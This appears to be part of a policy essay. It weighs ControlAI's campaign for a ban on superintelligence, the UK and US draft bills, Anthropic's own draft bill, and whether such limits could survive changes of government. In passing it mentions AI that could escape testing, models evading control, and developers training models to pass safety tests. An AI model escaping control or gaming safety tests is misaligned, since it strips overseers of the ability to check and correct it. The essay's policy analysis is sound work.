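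The content of the statement ControlAI asked its supporters to sign matters more than the pace. The statement mentions the risk of extinction, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't call for a ban, a licence or a limit on computing power, so an MP who wanted only compulsory safety tests could honestly sign it. lgonza considers the request demanding because the issue is new and technical. Signing is still far less demanding than voting against one's own party, and lgonza accepts that many campaigns stall between winning signatures and changing the law.

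Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law that began in 2005, shows how much support a successful campaign may need. About 200,000 people wrote letters, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. ControlAI had the support of roughly 46 MPs, about 7% of the Commons, after 16 months. At that rate, about 35 MPs a year, it would need more than ten further years to reach 412. ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive in three years. Support may well grow faster as AI incidents reach the news, but one-to-one briefings alone seem unlikely to win enough MPs in time.

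The AI industry has much better access to ministers than ControlAI does. Between late 2024 and late 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The count understates ControlAI's effort, because it has concentrated on backbenchers. But ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, so a campaign that wins over only backbenchers will usually get a debate but not a law.

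The campaign is at an earlier stage elsewhere. In the United States, ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. Most of the briefings were apparently for staff, since lgonza counted only 18 members of Congress briefed in roughly the first nine months. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

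### Britain's bill

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who worked with ControlAI on its kill switch amendment, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

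This letter is better evidence of support for the plan than the 125 signatures, because the people who signed it endorsed a specific ban. But they are a small part of a Parliament with 650 MPs and hundreds of peers, and the government has said it doesn't support the bill. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

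ControlAI's draft of the bill is a good guide to which parts of the 2024 plan it now thinks it can sell:

| Policy in A Narrow Path | Direct Institutional Plan | Draft UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Kept, for deliberate development | Kept, and covers reckless development too |
| Ban on AI that improves AI | Kept, as a ban on automated AI research | Kept, for research that people don't approve stage by stage |
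| Ban on AI that can escape | Kept in the national briefs | No separate ban, but hacking ability is restricted |
| Safety justification | Kept | Replaced by precautions that the Home Secretary sets |
| Licensing | Kept | Replaced by monitoring of computing power |
| Treaty | A later goal | The government must seek one |

The biggest change is that ControlAI's draft drops licensing, so a company could start a training run of any size without asking permission. The Home Secretary could order the company to stop, for up to six months at a time, if a dangerous ability in one of its systems was approaching a level that threatened national security, whether or not the company had broken a rule. Inspectors could also demand access to an AI system and test it without letting the company watch, which would make it harder for developers to train their models to pass the tests. These are strong powers,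 but the government would have to notice the danger itself, whereas a licence would require the company to justify a training run before starting it.

The draft bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it could neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids having to measure intelligence, and a minister worried about security may find it more convincing than one that compares AI with all of humanity. But nobody could safely test whether a system met it, so the bill would depend in practice on its rules about warning signs, such as skill at hacking, manipulation or acquiring money.

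The ban on automated research is narrower than Miotti's because it applies only if the AI shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. An engineer who asks a model to write training code would therefore commit no offence, whereas under Miotti's rule a court would have to decide whether they had. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents designed every study themselves would probably be illegal if repeated in Britain. The ban is also broader in one way, as it covers AI that designs AI chips on its own, which Miotti explicitly left out.

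A company could try to get around the ban on automated research by paying someone to approve whatever the AI proposed. The draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but only in judging whether an AI has a dangerous skill. Parliament should apply the same wording to the ban.

The draft also gives most of the new powers to the Home Secretary, who could delegate enforcement to a public authority but would remain responsible for it. A Narrow Path asks for politically independent regulators, which the critic of its China provisions called unrealistic in China. ControlAI has evidently decided that it can do without much of that independence in Britain.

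British ministers have not ruled out legislation altogether. The government told the House of Lords in February 2026 that it would legislate "where necessary" but without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026). In September it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, Figueiredo reported. An emergency power to shut down data centres could fit that description much more easily than a ban. ControlAI's amendment to create such a power was attached to the government's cyber security bill in March, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

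Votes on that bill suggest that government legislation is hard to change. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that in June MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have required ministers to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology. Backbenchers have little chance of forcing through a ban on superintelligence if the government's MPs will vote down even a request for a strategy.

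In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) reproduces, one supporter cited a more hopeful precedent, the Warnock committee on fertility treatment. The committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, and this helped set a standard around the world long before anyone could have broken the rule. That is a good argument for legislating early, but the embryo limit barely restricted researchers when it was new. ControlAI's ban on automated research would take away something AI companies already rely on, so they have much more reason to fight it.

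Sobel has the more modest aim of using the bill to make the government confront the threat. The bill has already partly done this, since ministers have had to take a public position. A later government could also use its text to act quickly after a serious accident, when opinion might change within weeks. This may be the most realistic way for the bill to become law, although it relies on an accident bad enough to frighten Parliament but not so bad that a law comes too late.

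### Congress, the White House and Anthropic's draft

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill to ban superintelligence. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the ban would be permanent, and the bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

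This is closer to Phase 0 than the British draft is, because developers would need permission before deploying a model. But that is too late if the model escapes during testing. The pause would guard against that danger only until the new rules took effect.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second part resembles the British definition. Under the first part, a court might find that companies were already selling superintelligence if it compared the best models with an average person, since those models already outperform most people at many kinds of mental work.

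Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said people "shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Their support weakens the claim that only outsiders want a ban, but it won't have much influence in Congress, where Republicans control both chambers and lawmakers have struggled to agree on far weaker rules.

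President Donald Trump has resisted recent calls for greater government oversight of AI, as Cappelletti notes, so he is unlikely to sign a law that lets a regulator refuse a company permission to train a model. His position also matters internationally, because a treaty to stop superintelligence would need the United States to join.

That resistance has put Trump at odds with company leaders Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who are asking for more regulation than he wants but far less than A Narrow Path proposes. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill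 to US lawmakers* (2026).

ControlAI would require the developer to show that a system is safe enough, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that the system is about to cause a disaster. The main problem with the draft is the word "imminent". A regulator may have good evidence that a model is getting better at AI research or at evading control without being able to say that any particular disaster is close. By the time the regulator could say so, the model might be too capable for anyone to stop. The draft might work reasonably well against a model that helps people attack a power grid, but it would do very little to prevent superintelligence.

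Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan already before Congress. Hashim wrote that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than existing law does. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates reacted angrily (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

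Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the draft bill put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things it would like to see passed. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are expected to leave out part of their wish list, but they are still showing lawmakers what they would settle for. That seems right, and it is bad news for ControlAI. Anthropic talks a lot about the dangers of AI, yet it was ready to start from a bill with no licensing and a very high bar for intervention, so less worried companies will presumably offer less.

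### Twenty years of elections

A country that passed the plan's measures would have to keep them through about four British general elections or five American presidential ones. A new government could repeal them with an ordinary majority. Success would also make the limits harder to defend, because voters would see the medicines and economic growth they had given up but not the disaster they had avoided. Each time the regulator lowered its compute thresholds, more companies would have a reason to campaign for repeal.

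Cross-party support offers some protection against a change of government. lgonza reports that a network of environmentally minded Conservative MPs shrank from more than 130 members to 49 after the party lost the 2024 election. ControlAI has recruited from all the main parties, and the September letter had Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP signatories, so it would probably lose fewer of its supporters if the government changed.

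A treaty would make repeal harder, because a government that left would have to answer to its partners and might face sanctions. The United States would find it difficult to join one, since treaties need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, but the treaty could require long notice before a withdrawal took effect. If a country had to wait two years, and inspectors kept their access throughout, the other members would have time to change its government's mind or prepare for its departure.
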